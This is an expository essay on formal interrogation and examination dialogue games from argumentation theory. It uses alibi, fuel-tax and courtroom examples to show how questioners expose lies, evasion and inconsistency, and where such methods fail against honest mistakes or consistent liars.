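# Interrogation Games for Detecting Deception

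## What an interrogation dialogue is

An interrogation game is a dialogue with rules in which one party asks questions to find out whether the other is deceiving it. Police interviews and courtroom cross-examinations are similar. Philosophers, logicians, economists and computer scientists have built simplified versions so that they can state exactly what the questioner may ask, what the answerer knows, and when the game ends. These include formal examination dialogues, in which the questioner tries to force a contradiction; Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which; and simulations with software agents named Deceiver and Interrogator.

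Someone stole a laptop from an office between eight and nine on a Tuesday evening. A detective asks a former employee where he was. He says he was at the eight o'clock showing at the cinema on Mill Street. She asks whether he stayed to the end. He says he did, and that he walked home at about ten. She then mentions that a fire alarm emptied the cinema at twenty to nine and that nobody went back in. After a moment, he says he must have gone on Monday instead.

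The detective is the questioner and the former employee is the respondent. If he was in the office at half past eight, his first answer was a lie, meaning a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants others to believe. Deception is the broader category of intentionally causing, or trying to cause, a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, and it can be done with true statements. Before she asks anything, the detective has a rough idea of the base rate, the share of people in his position who would be deceiving her. She should then use the likelihood ratio of each answer to update how likely she thinks it is that he is deceiving her. This ratio is how many times more probable the answer is from a deceptive respondent than from an honest one. A cornered liar might say "It must have been Monday", but so might an honest man who had mixed up his evenings, so the ratio is probably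 above one but far too low to settle whether he is lying.

Theory of mind is an agent's model of what another agent believes, wants and intends. The suspect needs it to guess which alibi the detective will accept, and the detective needs it to guess what the suspect would say if he had never been near the cinema.

### Moves, rules and commitments

A dialogue game is a formal model of conversation defined by a set of rules. *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009) describes seven kinds of rule. The first kind sets when the dialogue starts. The second lists the permitted utterances, which typically include asserting, questioning, contesting, justifying and retracting a statement. The third governs how utterances may follow one another; a common rule forbids a speaker to assert a proposition and later its negation without retracting the first. The other four determine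 what an utterance commits its speaker to, what happens when commitments conflict, who speaks next, and when the dialogue ends. None of these rules assigns payoffs, which is the main difference from the games of economics, and some dialogue games have no winner.

The rules on conflicting commitments matter to a questioner. Under one version, only the most recent assertion stays on record, so when the suspect changes his answer from Tuesday to Monday, the detective has no contradiction to point to. If the rules keep the earlier statement until he explicitly withdraws it, she can ask why he is withdrawing it.

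Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, reduces the same ingredients to three: a communication language, a protocol that determines the legal moves, and effect rules that update the participants' commitments. A move in his system has an identifier, a player, a speech act and a target, which is the earlier move it answers. Every reply either attacks its target or surrenders to it. In his example, Paul claims that his car is safe, Olga attacks by asking why, and he cites the airbag. She surrenders by conceding that the car has an airbag, but still denies that this makes it safe. In the alibi example, the fire alarm attacks the claim to have stayed to the end.

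Prakken is mainly interested in how strict the protocol should be. In the strictest systems, each player must answer the other's last move immediately, with a single move. This would severely hamper interrogators, who often leave an answer alone for twenty minutes and then return to it. Prakken's looser protocols allow a player to postpone a reply or go back to an earlier choice. But he also warns that the attack-or-surrender structure may suit investigations less well than disputes over a claim. A detective's opening question, such as "Where were you?", supports his point because it neither attacks nor concedes anything.

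Deception gets in through a component that sits outside the protocol. Xydis, Castagna and colleagues, in *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues*, define an agent's strategy as a function

S : D × KB → 2^M

where D is the history of the dialogue, KB is the agent's private knowledge, M is the set of moves and 2^M is the collection of all sets of moves. In words, the agent looks at what both sides have uttered so far and at what it privately knows, and picks out the moves it is willing to make. The detective sees D. She never sees KB, so she cannot tell whether the suspect's strategy reports his private knowledge or steers around it.

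Designers of dialogue systems disagree about whether the rules should refer to each player's private knowledge base. Xydis and colleagues describe one system whose protocol does, on the ground that nothing else will ensure honest and rational play. Other theorists hold that a protocol should enforce only coherence. Referring to the knowledge base may be sensible for a team of cooperating programs, but in a model of interrogation it assumes the problem away, because there is no need to interrogate a respondent who can assert only what he has grounds for.

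The questioner is left with commitments, which are statements that a speaker must publicly defend or withdraw, whether or not the speaker believes them. Most systems record these in a commitment store that every participant can read. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who described the store as "a kind of persona of beliefs; it need not correspond with his real beliefs" (quoted by McBurney and Parsons). The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe defined commitment more broadly, as an obligation to some course of action, with defending a statement as one case. The broader definition suits interrogation because a question can create an obligation to reply, which stays open until the respondent discharges it.

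So the detective can check the store for entries that contradict each other, entries that contradict something she knows independently, and questions that remain unanswered. None of these flaws is itself a lie, so she needs a further inference to conclude anything about what the suspect believes. How good that inference is depends on the kind of bad answer the suspect gave.

### Five kinds of bad answer

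A plain lie is in some ways the easiest deception to deal with, because it puts a false statement on record that other statements or evidence can contradict. Repeating the question does little good, since the liar can repeat the answer. Asking a suspect with a false alibi how the evening ended does more, because he has to invent a detail that the detective can check.

Now suppose he had bought a ticket, sat through the trailers and left by a side door. "I had a ticket for the eight o'clock showing" is true, so checking it with the box office helps him. The questioner can respond by narrowing the question until he can't give an answer that is true but misleading. Medieval inquisitors persistently tried to do this. In an exchange that Fordham University has put online, an inquisitor asks a suspected heretic whether he ever held a faith other than Rome's. The man answers that he believes what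 the Roman Church believes. The inquisitor objects that by "the Roman Church" he may mean members of his own sect who live in Rome. The man then offers to believe everything a Christian should believe. The inquisitor replies that this too could mean whatever the sect teaches, and demands a simple answer.

The chapter *How Heretics Talk, According to Bernard Gui and William Thorpe* finds equivocation, hedging and recontextualisation (moving words into a setting that changes their sense) in Gui's reports of conversations with suspected heretics. These are an inquisitor's accounts, though, and a frightened Catholic with nothing to hide could have given the same answers. The answers were very weak evidence of heresy until a follow-up question ruled out one of their meanings.

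Bullshit, in the philosophical sense, is speech without regard to truth. For example, the suspect might add that the cinema was packed and the audience loved the film, without knowing or caring whether this was true. This is not a lie, because he doesn't believe it is false. He isn't hiding a fact here that a question could expose, so it is better to ask "How do you know?" Contradictions also mean less here than they would from a careful liar, because someone who pays no attention to truth may contradict himself through inattention.

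Withholding gives the questioner the least to work with, because someone who leaves things out adds no statements to the store that can be tested for consistency. Only a direct question about the missing information exposes the omission, by drawing a refusal or an evasive answer, and the detective must already suspect what is missing to ask it. Even then, a refusal is ambiguous, since the suspect may, for example, have spent the evening with someone he would rather not name.

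Honest error is the opposite case, in which someone says something false without intending to deceive. If the man really did go on Monday and has confused the days, the fire alarm exposes his false statement just as it would expose a liar's, so it can't distinguish the two. Questions about how he remembers which day it was (who he met, what he did the next morning) might. Scoring an interrogation by the number of contradictions it produces therefore counts honest mistakes along with lies.

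### Interrogation among the types of dialogue

Walton and Krabbe's typology of 1995 sorts dialogues by what the participants know at the start, what each of them wants, and what they want together. Xydis and colleagues tabulate five of its types in roughly this form:

| Type | Starting point | What each party wants | Goal of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflict of opinions | To persuade the other | Resolve or clarify the issue |
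| Inquiry | Need for proof | To find and verify evidence | Prove or disprove a hypothesis |
| Information-seeking | Need for information | To acquire or give information | Exchange information |
| Negotiation | Conflict of interests | To get what it most wants | A settlement both can live with |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | To co-ordinate goals and actions | The best available course of action |

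There is also the eristic dialogue, a quarrel in which people vent grievances instead of physically fighting. Interrogation is not listed separately. Walton (2003), in *The interrogation as a type of dialogue*, classes it as a subspecies of information-seeking and gives it a normative model, a standard of how an interrogation should go that can be used to judge real ones. He specifies the participants, their goals, the conversational rules and the techniques.

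In the alibi, the participants are unequal because the detective lacks a piece of information and believes the suspect has it. Their goals conflict, since she wants the truth about Tuesday evening and the suspect, if he is guilty, wants her to leave without it. The rules also have to differ from those of ordinary questioning. In *Questions and answers in dialogue*, Walton (2012) says a respondent is normally obliged to answer directly if possible, and otherwise to be as informative as possible, because a question is presumed to be a sincere request for information. Neither the obligation nor the presumption holds in the alibi. The suspect may be trying to be as uninformative as possible, and when the detective asked whether he stayed to the end, she already knew that nobody had. Walton's analysis of techniques covers negotiation tactics as well as deceptive tactics of the kind that logicians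 class as traditional fallacies.

An interrogation can be classed as an information-seeking dialogue, although the standard example of that type is a traveller asking for directions from a local who tries to help. The argument is that the detective starts the dialogue because she needs to know something and thinks the suspect knows it. They do not start with a difference of opinion to resolve or a scarce good to divide. The dialogue can end when she gets the information or gives up on getting it from him. On this view, the suspect's reluctance changes the methods used but not the type of dialogue.

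But the table's middle columns do not fit so easily. A guilty suspect wants neither to acquire information nor to give it, and there is no exchange that suspect and questioner both want. McBurney and Parsons offer a solution, though it weakens the typology. They object to saying that a dialogue has a goal, since only participants can have goals. A participant may enter a negotiation purely to delay an agreement, or to gather information, and may hide the fact. If they are right, "information-seeking" describes what the questioner is doing and the purpose both parties outwardly accept, while the respondent's real aim can be anything. In *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?*, Cogan, Parsons and McBurney also worked systematically through the typology's preconditions. They found inconsistencies, along with types of dialogue missing from Walton and Krabbe's list, which Walton and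 Krabbe had never claimed was complete.

Real interrogations also mix types of dialogue. An offer of lenient treatment in return for a name is a negotiation within the questioning. Changing Minds' *Interrogation Is*, a popular reference page, separates interrogations by whether they seek information the respondent will freely give, information he wants to withhold, or a confession. The page cites no research, but its last category does raise a problem for Walton's classification. A questioner who has already decided that the suspect took the laptop, and wants only his admission, is trying to change what he is publicly committed to, which is much closer to persuasion than to seeking information in the ordinary sense.

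### Examination dialogue

The detective asks some questions to gather facts about the laptop and the office, such as "Who else had a key?", and others to test the suspect and his story, such as "Did you stay to the end?" Walton (2006), in *Examination dialogue*, treats the second kind of questioning as a separate type, in which one party questions another, sometimes critically or even antagonistically, to find out what that party knows about something. He finds it above all in law and in arguments that rest on expert opinion, and he treats it as central to the question-and-answer systems built into expert software. University vivas, Socratic teaching and political interviews also fit his description.

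The examiner may already know the answer. She wants to learn the respondent's position, either to gauge how well he understands the subject or to expose an inconsistency in his position. Walton gives two groups of examples, examination and cross-examination at trial, and the critical reading of religious and philosophical texts. The second group shows that an examination does not need a reluctant respondent, because a reader can question a text and find that two passages disagree, even though the text cannot decide to mislead the reader during the questioning.

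In his later book *Witness Testimony Evidence*, Walton treats the examination of witnesses as peirastic dialogue, from the Greek word for testing, and interrogation as a separate type with its own rules. In practice the two are mixed, and the detective switches between them within a minute. Her question about the end of the film is examination, but it also serves the interrogation, because if the respondent's story fails the test, she has less reason to believe the rest of what he has told her.

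### Can an argument in an interrogation be correct?

In his 2003 paper, Walton mainly asks whether arguments in an interrogation can be correct at all. One view is that interrogation is a degenerate form of rational discussion, in which one side traps and the other evades. Another is that arguments in a well-conducted interrogation are correct and successful when they serve the proper aims of that type of dialogue. A normative model of interrogation makes sense only if the second view is at least tenable.

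It also fits the way Walton had long explained fallacies. *Critical faults and fallacies of questioning* (Walton, 1991) treats a fallacy as an argument technique that someone abuses to hinder the rules of a normal, reasonable dialogue. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1992) explains several informal fallacies as shifts from one type of dialogue to another. On this account, a move that is fallacious in one type of dialogue can be legitimate in another. The account also supports an objection to some police methods, though not to announced interrogation. A detective who starts interrogating a suspect during a friendly chat about films has changed the type of dialogue without telling the suspect, who keeps answering under rules that no longer apply.

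Loaded questions are a harder case. "What did you do with the laptop after you left the cinema?" presupposes the theft, so any direct answer commits the respondent to having taken it. Whether this does damage depends on the rules about what each party may say. If the respondent may reject the presupposition ("I never had it"), the question does little harm to an innocent man and might lead a guilty one to give himself away. If the questioner accepts only direct answers, she will get the same commitment from both men and won't learn from it which of them took the laptop. That version fails as information-seeking, and Walton's approach can explain why without appealing to politeness.

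The weak spot in Walton's standard is the word "proper", because somebody has to decide what the aims of interrogation are, and a practice can follow strict rules while its aims are terrible. The *Pragma-Dialectical Analysis Of The Inquisition* (1998) describes how experienced inquisitors wrote manuals for their successors, with firm procedural requirements, reasons for those requirements, and advice on interrogation and torture. Much of this would have met a standard based on how the inquisitors understood their own practice. If McBurney and Parsons are right that dialogues have no goals of their own, the problem is worse, because the proper aim then has to come from a court, a legislature or a moral argument. Accurate answers would not make torture permissible either, so we can use Walton's standard to judge the reasoning in an interrogation, but not to decide whether anyone may conduct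 it that way.

Even when the aim is true information, a deceptive tactic may serve it. Suppose the detective made up the fire alarm. A man who sat through the film can tell her there was no alarm, but a man who was elsewhere cannot know that and may well play along. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of deceptive respondents and 5% of honest ones play along, a likelihood ratio of 12. If one in five suspects is deceptive, 100 suspects would include 20 deceivers, of whom 12 play along, and 80 honest people, of whom 4 do. Three quarters of those who accept the false alarm are then deceiving her.

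By contrast, hours of pressure might extract confessions from 80 in 100 guilty suspects and 40 in 100 innocent ones, even if the questioner never says anything false. If one suspect in five is guilty, 100 suspects yield 48 confessions, only 16 of them from guilty people. The pressure produces more confessions but is a much worse source of information.

So the bluff can pass Walton's test if honest respondents do resist it, which is an empirical question that no theory of fallacies can answer. It also has a drawback that the arithmetic omits. A real alarm could help an honest man who had confused his evenings correct himself, but an invented one may lead an honest man with an accurate memory to trust the detective over himself and reply that he must have gone on Monday.

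## Exposing falsehood through contradiction

The fire alarm helps the detective because it conflicts with the suspect's story about staying to the end. Most conflicts are harder to see. A respondent can give five answers that each sound reasonable, though nobody could sensibly hold all five, and the questioner has to notice which ones clash. Logicians have modeled this task, and several of their models start from a simple way of drawing arguments as a graph.

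### Arguments as a graph

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed recording only which arguments attack which, and ignoring their content. His argumentation framework is a pair ⟨X, A⟩, where X is a finite set of arguments and A is a set of ordered pairs ⟨x, y⟩ of those arguments, each meaning that x attacks y. In a diagram, each argument is a dot and each attack is an arrow.

A dispute over the alibi might involve three arguments. Argument a is that the suspect sat through the film, so he wasn't in the office. Argument b, that an alarm emptied the cinema at twenty to nine, attacks a. Argument c, that the alarm record comes from a different cinema, attacks b. Nothing attacks c, so we accept it and delete b. That leaves a unattacked, so we accept it too. On any graph without loops, we can likewise accept every unattacked argument, delete the arguments they attack, and repeat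 until every argument has been accepted or deleted. Bench-Capon (2003) shows in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of attacks.

Graphs with loops need a few definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends a member if each of that member's attackers is attacked by something in the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and a preferred extension is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set. This is roughly a position that somebody could hold against every objection in the graph, and a graph can have more than one.

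Bench-Capon's abstract example of a graph with two preferred extensions fits the alibi. Suppose that the footpath and the bus route from the cinema both go past the office. The detective claims that the suspect passed the office, and he denies it. She argues that if he walked home, he passed it. He replies that he didn't walk. She then argues that he must have taken the bus, so he passed it anyway. He can't answer that he walked, because he has just denied it. Both preferred extensions contain the claim that he passed the office, but only one contains the claim that he walked. The detective has made him admit by argument alone that he passed the office, but she needs evidence to find out how he got home.

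### Attacks that fail

People often disagree even though neither side has made a mistake. In Bench-Capon's example, one person wants to raise taxes to promote equality and another wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each may accept that the other's policy would achieve its aim but think that aim matters less. In Dung's graph, the two arguments attack each other, and there is no basis for choosing between them.

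Bench-Capon's value-based framework adds a set V of values and a function η that assigns to each argument the value it promotes. An audience is an ordering of the values. If x attacks y, the attack succeeds and x defeats y unless the audience prefers η(y) to η(x). So an audience that puts equality first can agree that lower taxes would help enterprise and still want to raise taxes. An attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds. So does an attack that doesn't refer to values, such as pointing out a factual error, provided the audience accepts the attacking argument.

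If the audience has ranked all the values, and no loop in the graph consists entirely of arguments with the same value, there is exactly one preferred extension. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, note that a program can find it in time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. A questioner who knew how the respondent ranked his values could therefore work out everything he ought to accept, but usually she doesn't know the ranking and has to ask.

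### The examination game

Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon's *Discovering Inconsistency through Examination Dialogues* (2005) turned this kind of questioning into a game. Both players know the graph and the value that each argument promotes, but only the respondent knows how he ranks the values.

The questioner plays ASK(p) to ask for his view of argument p, and she may ask about each argument only once. He replies ACCEPT(p), DENY(p) or NO-COMMENT(p). She can end the game with one of three moves:

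- **FOUND(p, ACCEPT)** or **FOUND(p, DENY)**: she claims to know his view of an argument on which he refused to comment. She wins.
- **RESOLVE(S)**: she claims that his replies about the arguments in the set S can't all be correct, given the graph. S can include only arguments on which he gave a definite answer. She wins.
- **CONCEDE**: she can't work out what he refused to tell her, and she can't expose an inconsistency in what he did tell her. He wins.

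She may play FOUND or RESOLVE only if she can justify the claim. With three arguments, a game lasts at most seven moves: three questions, three replies and a closing move.

The paper's example has three arguments in a loop: x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks x. Arguments x and z promote value A, and y promotes value B. The paper doesn't specify what these arguments or values are, but in an invented interview with a minister about fuel tax, A could be fairness and B could be clean air.

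- x: the tax should stay where it is, because a rise would hit rural drivers hardest (fairness).
- y: fuel should cost drivers more, because they would then drive less (clean air).
- z: rural drivers should get the extra tax back as a rebate, so that they lose nothing (fairness).

The rebate removes the complaint in x, but it also makes fuel cheap again for some drivers, which is why y attacks z.

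| The minister puts first | Attacks that succeed | Attack that fails | He should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (A) | x on y, z on x | y on z | y and z |
| Clean air (B) | y on z, z on x | x on y | x and y |

If he puts fairness first, y's attack on the rebate fails, so z stands. z defeats x, which was the only argument against y, so y stands as well. He therefore wants the higher tax with a rebate. If he puts clean air first, x's attack on y fails, and y defeats z. Nothing else defeats x, so x stands too. He then thinks that the tax should rise without a rebate, and that rural drivers have a fair complaint which clean air outweighs.

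He must accept y in both cases, and exactly one of x and z. Denying y therefore loses to RESOLVE, and refusing to comment on it loses to FOUND, since the questioner already knows his view. Once he accepts y, the result depends on what he tells her about x and z.

| Replies on x and z | Questioner's closing move | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | RESOLVE | Questioner |
| Denies both | RESOLVE | Questioner |
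| Answers on one, refuses on the other | FOUND | Questioner |
| Refuses on both | CONCEDE | Respondent |
| Accepts one, denies the other | CONCEDE | Respondent |

The bottom row covers both truthful replies and a complete reversal of the truth. A minister who privately puts clean air first, and does not intend to pay a rebate, can accept z and deny x. An honest minister who puts fairness first would give the same replies, and Dunne and colleagues point out that the questioner can't detect the reversal.

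If an honest minister answers all three questions, the questioner also has to concede. He gets the same score as the liar, so a win for the respondent is not evidence of honesty.

FOUND has a related weakness. Suppose the minister puts clean air first, falsely denies x, and refuses to comment on z. The questioner can infer from the graph and his denial that he accepts z, and she can justify each step. But he doesn't, because she has only worked out what would follow if his denial of x were true.

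### Refusing to answer

In this game, refusing to answer a question hurts the respondent only if the questioner can infer the missing answer from his other answers. Refusing both x and z is therefore useful, but refusing only one of them is not. Refusing every question fails because of y, and lying in every answer also fails. A respondent with something to hide has to decide which questions to answer truthfully, which to answer falsely and which to refuse.

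The rules give the person being questioned no way to say "I don't know". *The Interpretation of Questions in Dialogue* distinguishes that reply from a refusal. A speaker who answers directly or admits ignorance has accepted the question, while one who says "I won't answer" has rejected it. An honest witness often has no view on a point, and if NO-COMMENT is the only reply open to her, she looks the same as someone who is hiding one.

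Choosing when to refuse can also be very hard. Dunne and colleagues report that deciding whether a refusal on a given argument loses is coNP-complete. A refusal can be shown to be safe with rankings of the values that leave the respondent's view of the argument open, and these are quick to check. Showing that a refusal loses requires ruling out all such rankings. The number of possible rankings grows rapidly, from 6 for three values to 3,628,800 for ten. Nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of growth in the worst case, and a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems that have resisted decades of attempts.

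This result concerns the hardest cases. Bench-Capon expects disputes to involve few values compared with the number of arguments, and says that two values are often enough. Two values can be ranked in only two ways, so anyone can check both rankings by hand. But the problem remains hard with many values. Dunne (2007), in *Uncontested Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation*, reports that deciding whether every audience must accept an argument is still coNP-complete when the graph is a simple branching tree and no more than three arguments share a value.

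The questioner faces a similar search, and the 2005 paper sketches how a program could do it. The program writes a logical formula with true-or-false variables for whether the respondent accepts each argument and which values he prefers to others. The formula is true only when the accepted arguments form an admissible set for a valid ordering of the values. The program then fills in his replies. If no way of filling in the rest makes the formula true, he has contradicted himself. If only one way does, the program has found the views he withheld. Dunne and colleagues left open how much the questioner gains from a limit on refusals or false replies, and how she should choose her questions if she can't ask about everything.

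### Questions that force a choice

The interviewer learns almost nothing about the minister's priorities by asking whether he accepts y, since he should agree whatever they are. It is much more useful to ask why he accepts it. In *Asking the Right Question*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2008) look for questions like this, which a respondent can't answer without revealing something about his principles.

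The example has seven arguments, A1 to A7. Three of them form the same kind of loop as before: A6 attacks A5, A5 attacks A7, and A7 attacks A6. A5 promotes a value v1, and the other two promote v2. An audience that prefers v2 accepts A2, A4, A5 and A7, while an audience that prefers v1 accepts A2, A4, A5 and A6. Both audiences accept A2, A4 and A5, so a yes-or-no question about any of these is wasted.

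The questioner instead asks, "How is A5 defended?" The respondent can answer the attack from A6 in two ways, and each commits him to a ranking of v1 and v2. He can reply that A7 defeats A6, but A5 attacks A7, so he can rely on A7 only if he prefers v2 to v1. Or he can reply that A6 doesn't defeat A5, which is true only if he prefers v1 to v2.

The same question about A2 would achieve much less. A2 and A4 form an admissible set in Dung's original sense, so together they counter every attack on either without any appeal to values. The respondent can give that defence without revealing his priorities. Bench-Capon and colleagues therefore advise the questioner to challenge arguments that every audience accepts but that have no such value-free defence. As Dunne explains, different audiences accept these arguments for different reasons, and the questioner wants to hear those reasons.

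In the fuel tax interview, this means asking the minister what he would tell rural drivers. He will find it hard to give a real answer without either promising them the rebate or telling them that clean air matters more.

The minister can still refuse to answer or lie. If he intends to pay no rebate, he can promise one as easily here as in reply to the earlier questions. The question gets him to rank fairness and clean air, but it doesn't show whether he actually uses that ranking. The interviewer can then test his commitment elsewhere, for example by asking about a tax on heating, where the two conflict again.

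### But-then questions

The interviewer can also accept a claim for the sake of argument and make the speaker follow it to a conclusion he dislikes. Caminada notes in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* that earlier dialogue games concentrated on asking for reasons, so the speaker works backwards from his claim to premises that both sides might accept. Socrates usually worked forwards from the claim to its consequences, as barristers do in cross-examination, and Caminada adds a move called "but-then" for this kind of questioning.

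In his example, a speaker claims that there will be a lasting tax cut next year. The questioner asks whether a cut wouldn't produce a budget deficit, and the speaker agrees. She asks whether a deficit wouldn't bring a fine from Brussels, and he agrees again. She then argues that there won't be any money left for a lasting tax cut, and he has to admit that she is right. She has refuted his claim using only his own answers, without offering any evidence herself.

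Each step relies on a defeasible rule, which normally holds but allows exceptions. In a second version of the dialogue, the speaker defends his claim by appealing to such an exception. When the questioner brings up the fine, he replies that France and Germany also have deficits, and that the European Union is unlikely to enforce a rule against the interests of its dominant members. This is an undercutting attack because it shows that a deficit is no longer a good reason to expect a fine, without showing that there will be no fine. The questioner then accepts that the tax cut will happen.

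A but-then question also commits the two sides to different things. In Caminada's notation, C_P(η) means that speaker P is committed to the statement η. When questioner O asks whether η doesn't follow from what P has claimed, she takes on the commitment C_O(C_P(η)), which means she is committed to the claim that P is committed to η. She can still think η is nonsense. If her chain of questions succeeds, P may end up committed to every statement in it without O being committed to any of them.

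A but-then question also shifts the burden of proof. He has to find an exception to the rule that deficits lead to fines, whereas she would have to defend the rule if she asserted it. Caminada thinks this is reasonable when both parties accept the rule, as two lawyers arguing under the same law do. It is much less reasonable in a police interview. A detective may say, "But if you were at home, your phone would have connected to the mast on your street," to a suspect who has no idea how phone masts work. If he agrees, the detective learns very little about where he was.

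In a later paper, *A formal account of Socratic-style argumentation*, Caminada treats these chains as arguments that start from the other side's statements instead of agreed premises. In *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion*, Caminada, Dvořák and Vesic also recast Dung's preferred extensions as this type of discussion, so the two approaches are more similar than they first seem.

### Credibility in front of a jury

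Most interrogations that matter have an audience, such as a jury or the viewers of a debate. *Credibility and its Attacks* (Venant, Asher and Dégremont, 2014) models how that audience's opinion of a speaker changes, without trying to read his intentions. Under its definition, a speaker loses credibility when someone shows that he committed himself to something absurd or clearly refutable, and doing so was plausibly in his interest if nobody objected. A claim can be refutable because it conflicts with something he said earlier or with something everyone present takes for granted.

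A speaker can be committed to a claim without stating it. Venant and colleagues distinguish between what follows from every interpretation of a speaker's words, from the most natural interpretations, and from only some. In the 1988 American vice-presidential debate, Dan Quayle said that he had as much experience in Congress as Jack Kennedy had when he ran for president. Lloyd Bentsen replied that he had known Kennedy, and that Quayle was no Jack Kennedy. Quayle hadn't literally claimed to be Kennedy's equal, but his words invited the comparison, and Bentsen attacked it. Quayle could have objected that Bentsen had misread him, but that would have been a weak defence because it meant giving up the point of his remark.

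Their courtroom example is harder for the questioner. A prosecutor asked a witness named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich for about six months. This implied that he had never had one himself, but he hadn't said so. The prosecutor moved on, but Venant and colleagues suggest that he should have asked whether Bronston personally had ever had an account there. If Bronston had said yes, his previous answer would have looked like an attempt to mislead.

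The jury in the model thinks of each speaker as either GOOD or BAD and revises the probability of BAD after each turn. A successful attack raises it, and an attack on a strong commitment is harder to explain away than one on a weak implication. The jury also discounts the speaker's good points:

score = P(GOOD) × (value of his arguments so far)

The paper has the jury start with a zero probability that a speaker is BAD and then update it by Bayes' rule. This is a technical flaw, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds, so odds of zero stay at zero and no attack could raise the probability that a speaker is BAD. A small positive starting probability fixes this. Suppose it is 5%, and each successful attack is four times as likely against a BAD speaker as against a GOOD one. One attack raises the probability of BAD to about 17%, and a second raises it to about 46%. Arguments worth 10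 points would then score 9.5 at the start, 8.3 after one attack and 5.4 after two.

This matches the paper's view that a speaker usually loses credibility gradually. But it depends on the jury giving each attack the right weight, and the paper's third case shows how difficult that can be. A lawyer kept asking about a nerve that a surgeon had divided during an operation. The witness eventually answered "Correct" to a question that presupposed the surgeon had torn the nerve apart. When he tried to correct himself, the lawyer accused him of taking a hint from the defence. Venant and colleagues think the first slip should count for little, since it was a trick question, and that the correction should hurt his credibility considerably. Juries may well react that way, but an honest, tired witness who noticed that he had agreed to the wrong word would lose credibility in the same way.

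### Honest mistakes and consistent lies

Dunne and colleagues write that probing for inconsistency "increases confidence in the veracity of R's beliefs", where R is the respondent. Most of the techniques above rely on a similar idea when used to detect deception. It holds only if liars contradict themselves more often than honest people do when asked the same questions.

Honest people contradict themselves for several reasons. The man with the tax cut believed his claim but had missed one of its consequences. The medical witness agreed to a loaded question. A respondent may also have no settled ranking of his values until someone asks. Following the philosopher John Searle, Bench-Capon and colleagues argued in 2007 that people usually form such preferences while reasoning about what to do, so a theory can't assume that they bring them to the discussion. If the minister puts fairness first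 on fuel and clean air first on heating, he may still be working out what he thinks. Requiring that a refuted claim be in the speaker's interest filters out some honest mistakes, but not an innocent suspect's mistake about his alibi, because he benefits from the alibi just as a guilty man would.

How much the test reveals depends on how often liars contradict themselves. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 out of 100 respondents are deceptive and that close questioning leads 10% of the honest ones, or 8 people, to contradict themselves. If the liars are careless and 60% of them contradict themselves, that adds 12 people, so a contradiction makes deception 60% likely. Of the 80 people who pass the test by avoiding contradiction, 8 are liars, so passing lowers the probability of deception from 20% to 10%. If the liars have prepared and only 5% of them contradict themselves, eight of the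 nine people who do so are honest. Of the 91 who pass, 19 are liars, so passing slightly raises the probability of deception, from 20% to about 21%.

A respondent can easily prepare for the 2005 game. He picks a ranking of the values that he doesn't hold, works out what somebody with that ranking would accept, and answers every question as that person would. He never refuses, so the questioner can't play FOUND. His replies fit a possible ranking, so she can't play RESOLVE. The coNP-completeness result doesn't make this hard, because it concerns the effects of refusing, and he can quickly find all the answers for one complete ranking. A suspect can avoid contradiction in the same way by describing in detail a visit to the cinema that he really made on a different night.

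To catch him, the questioner needs evidence that he can't get around by reordering his values. Suppose the questioner has a Treasury document showing there is no money for a rebate. This adds a fourth argument, f, which attacks z. The attack is factual, so if both sides accept the document, no ranking of values can protect z. A minister who puts fairness first must now accept x and give up the tax rise, and one who puts clean air first must accept both x and y. The lying minister accepted y and z while denying x, which no ranking now allows, so RESOLVE wins.

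Like the fire alarm, the document exposes honest mistakes as well as lies. To find out whether the minister knew there was no money, the interviewer could look for a record that he had read the document before he made the promise. When she discloses the document also matters, because a minister who sees it before the interview can choose a position that fits it.

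## Choosing questions when answers may be false

In the examination game, the interviewer knows every argument from the start and only has to find out which ones the minister accepts. A detective usually knows less. She has to ask a question, work out what follows from the answer and then choose the next question, even though some of the answers may be false. How well she can do depends mostly on what stops the respondent from lying whenever he likes, and models make very different assumptions about that.

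### Hintikka's interrogative model

In *Socratic Epistemology*, the logician Jaakko Hintikka treats the search for knowledge as a game between an inquirer and a source of answers, which could be a witness or an experiment. The inquirer begins with a theory and a question she wants to settle, such as whether the suspect was in the office. Each of her moves is either deductive, where she draws a conclusion from her premises, or interrogative, where she asks the source a question and adds the answer to her premises.

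*Towards Paraconsistent Inquiry* (Başkent, 2016) describes two restrictions on what the interrogator may ask. She must first establish whatever her question presupposes, so she can't ask what the suspect did with the laptop until she has shown that he took it. In one version of the model, she may also ask only about simple statements, since she can work out the compound ones herself.

Hintikka traces the distinction between the two moves to Aristotle, who wanted to win the questioning contests held in Plato's Academy. A good cross-examiner can predict a witness's answers, and Aristotle noticed that some answers are perfectly predictable because the witness's earlier answers imply them. The questioner can supply these herself. If the suspect says that he was in the cinema from eight until ten, the detective doesn't need to ask whether he was there at nine. She might still ask, though, because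 the suspect would contradict himself if he denied it.

Hintikka thinks that the rules of logic determine which inferences are allowed but not which are worth making, just as the rules of chess define the legal moves but not how to play well. His main result about good play applies when all of a source's answers are known to be true. He argues that choosing the best question is then essentially the same as choosing the best premise in a deduction, because a trustworthy answer becomes a premise. A question is therefore worth asking if its answer would be a useful premise.

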